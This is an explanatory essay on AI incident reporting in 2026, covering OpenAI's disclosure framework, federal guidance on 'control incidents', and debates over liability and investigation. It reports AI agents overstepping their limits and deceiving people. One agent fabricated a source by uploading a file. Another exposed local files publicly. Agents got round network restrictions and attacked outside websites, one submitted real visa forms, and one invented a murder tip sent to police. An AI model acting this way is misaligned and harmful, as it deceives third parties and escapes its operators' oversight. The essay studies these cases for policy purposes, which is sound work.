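OpenAI acknowledged in early September 2026 that it had not told the public about its agents' posts on the wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had documented the posts a day earlier. OpenAI promised rules for disclosing "misalignment", by which it means behaviour that does not match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It published the rules on 16 September.

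Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it. They put each case on one of three tracks:

- Cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
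- Cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed timetable.

The slow track includes cases where OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, so the failures that matter most to outsiders may have no deadline. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. But OpenAI could set a maximum delay, or publish a short notice early and the full account later.

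OpenAI released six reports with the framework. The Indian Express reports that in one case, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite the file as its source. The public learned of this about 11 months later. In another case, from April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share the files, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link.

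Other developers could test for both behaviours, but OpenAI warned that the reports are not evidence of how common these behaviours are. Outsiders also cannot see the cases that OpenAI decides not to publish.

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would involve many organisations. Channel Dive reports that a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drew up the plan, and that the Linux Foundation, one of the alliance's lead members, invited comments on it. Members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. They would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security and legal limits.

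The exchange would look for patterns across incidents and publish recommendations. It would resemble NASA's aviation reporting system more than OpenAI's framework does, because people outside the company would read the reports. But it would cover only the organisations that joined, and companies with embarrassing failures would have the most reason not to join.

### Twenty visa forms and a false tip

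On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

According to Anthropic, a model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. The practice version did not work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats this as the explanation for the visa applications. That is plausible, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not say which agency received the form.

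After searching its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic widened the review to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and then to less serious cases. The wider search also found a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for information about the case. It invented a claim that someone matching a supposed description had been near the scene, and submitted it to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it.

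Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident, so a 24-hour deadline would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 73. Anthropic could have shortened the delay far more by checking its transcripts sooner.

Other companies were slow too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A security company executive wrote the article, but the delays do not depend on his opinion.

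### The federal response

The day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared in a statement that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional." ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

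The demand may have little legal force. No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the task force is not a regulator, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo's commentary argues that both governments must first find a way to get the information, because the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide what the governments would need.

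The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. On 16 October, the day after that appointment became public, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guidance's main definition. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions without instruction, and these compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. Unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders could both qualify. According to Hoefer, it does not matter whether anyone outside the company is affected. The definition would probably have covered the agents' behaviour at OpenAI from the time they first got round the network restrictions,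 weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. But it does not treat an action as uninstructed if an attacker directed it through a prompt injection, so a case like EchoLeak, the weakness in Copilot, would not count. This separates failures of control from ordinary hacking, although a designer might want to study both, since the same restrictions on an agent's access could limit the damage from either.

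The agencies ask organisations to preserve model weights and test environments so that investigators can use them. They also ask organisations to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency, and to make public disclosures as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to incidents, possibly adding a separate part on malfunctions and misuse.

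TechRadar's article objects that the guidance is written for the organisations that train and test agents, not for those that agents attack or mislead. By its count, about half of the 30 or so incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. It advises potential victims to keep their own logs and to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. Epoch's staff had such logs when agents attacked their website, but the Philadelphia police had little reason to suspect that an AI model had written a tip.

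In November Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. Congress may act separately. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, there are signs that large majorities in both chambers might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Overriding a presidential veto of such a law would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

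### Learning and blame

For *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They compare systems on seven points:

- the system's goal
- who reports, and to whom
- the type of incident
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
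- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Some systems aim to help people learn from failures, and others to hold somebody responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Engineers are more likely to describe their own mistakes if nobody will punish them, while a regulator that wants to punish a company needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim suggest that governments could run two separate systems, one for each goal.

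The US government has not settled on either goal. The task force's October statement warned that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". According to Shorouk News, task force officials urged federal agencies in November to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because fear of regulatory action might discourage reporting. But the Department of Justice had just announced its own task force, whose work will include organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company's lawyers would have good reason to wait for a clearer promise of limited liability before reporting an incident.

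Hoefer explains why companies worry about candid reports. Such a report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need these details, but people who want to sue or prosecute the company can use them too. Federal agencies can relax their own enforcement, but an injured person could normally still sue.

GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect a company that reports early and candidly. Like the immunity for pilots who report to NASA, the protection could have limits. It might cover a company that reports a near miss, but not one whose agent injured someone. Break-ins with modest damage would be harder to classify, because a company in Hugging Face's position might reasonably expect compensation even if the developer had reported everything within a day.

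### The case against wider duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, argues that governments should distinguish incident reporting from the informal exchange of safety information. It warns that rules combining the two could be badly scoped or hard to enforce, or could harm cooperation because companies share less when they fear exposure. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the argument is consistent with Wei and Heim's finding that learning and accountability often need separate systems.

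A wide duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for failures. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have recognised the false tip as a model's work before the company searched its transcripts. If every discovery brings a legal duty, bad publicity and a possible penalty, a company can avoid some of these by searching less. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to check a sample of transcripts and publish the number checked, so that readers can tell whether a low count of failures followed a careful search or none.

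Overload is the objection with the best evidence. Macrae describes the same problem in hospitals. NIST's centre for advanced AI is one of the two bodies that would receive voluntary reports under the October guidance, but its annual budget is only $15 million, according to Delo. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million.

These problems are a reason to sort reports, but not necessarily to exclude near misses. The federal crash-reporting rules for self-driving cars already set different deadlines for serious and minor crashes. An AI rule could similarly require a full report when an agent breaks into another organisation's system, and a monthly summary of blocked attempts. The summary would take little time to read, and officials could use a sudden increase to decide where to look.

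### Failures outside the largest companies

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for defining the models it covers by the money and computing power needed to train them. A smaller model can also do harm if somebody connects it to a browser, a bank account or other people's computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. Matias and Zhang want the law to consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

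Matias and Zhang also point out that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what goes wrong. Suppose a clinic buys an appointment assistant that a small company has built on an open model, and the assistant starts cancelling urgent appointments. The clinic would notice first, the small company would have the logs, and the model's developer might never hear of it. A reporting rule that applied only to the developer would then produce no report. They therefore recommend collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain and making reports easier to file.

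Wei and Heim cite an aviation study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation filed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

AI failures, though, are often harder to recognise than bird strikes. Matias and Zhang note that the field has no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. If the clinic reported a "cancelled appointment" and the software company a "tool error", officials could easily count one failure twice or miss the connection between the reports. Collecting reports from more people would help much more if every report described the system, its version and the time of the event in the same way.

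### Who investigates, and who learns the result

A report completes the first of the four steps in learning from failure, because someone in authority now knows about the event. The report need not explain the cause. According to GovAI, EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

GovAI recommends independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible. Both would help investigators in cases like the attempted break-ins at Canadian and US government websites, which Transluce could not confidently trace to a company. Matias and Zhang add that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers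 have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators therefore need records that the agent could not have altered.

The AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September plan to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent committee that will assess compliance with the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027. But auditors who check a company's controls do not necessarily investigate particular failures. They may also find it harder than the NTSB does to publish unwelcome conclusions, because the company hires them.

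Reports can stay confidential and still help other developers. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Other companies can learn from a summary that a kind of failure exists, but it will probably leave out the technical details they need to prevent it. An AI agency could also send specific, anonymised warnings as NASA does, although so few companies run the most advanced models that a detailed description might easily identify one.

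GovAI also recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures, with officials checking that they carry them out. That would extend reporting to the third step, a change in the design. Its seven recommendations don't include reporting usage figures, which officials would need for the fourth step.
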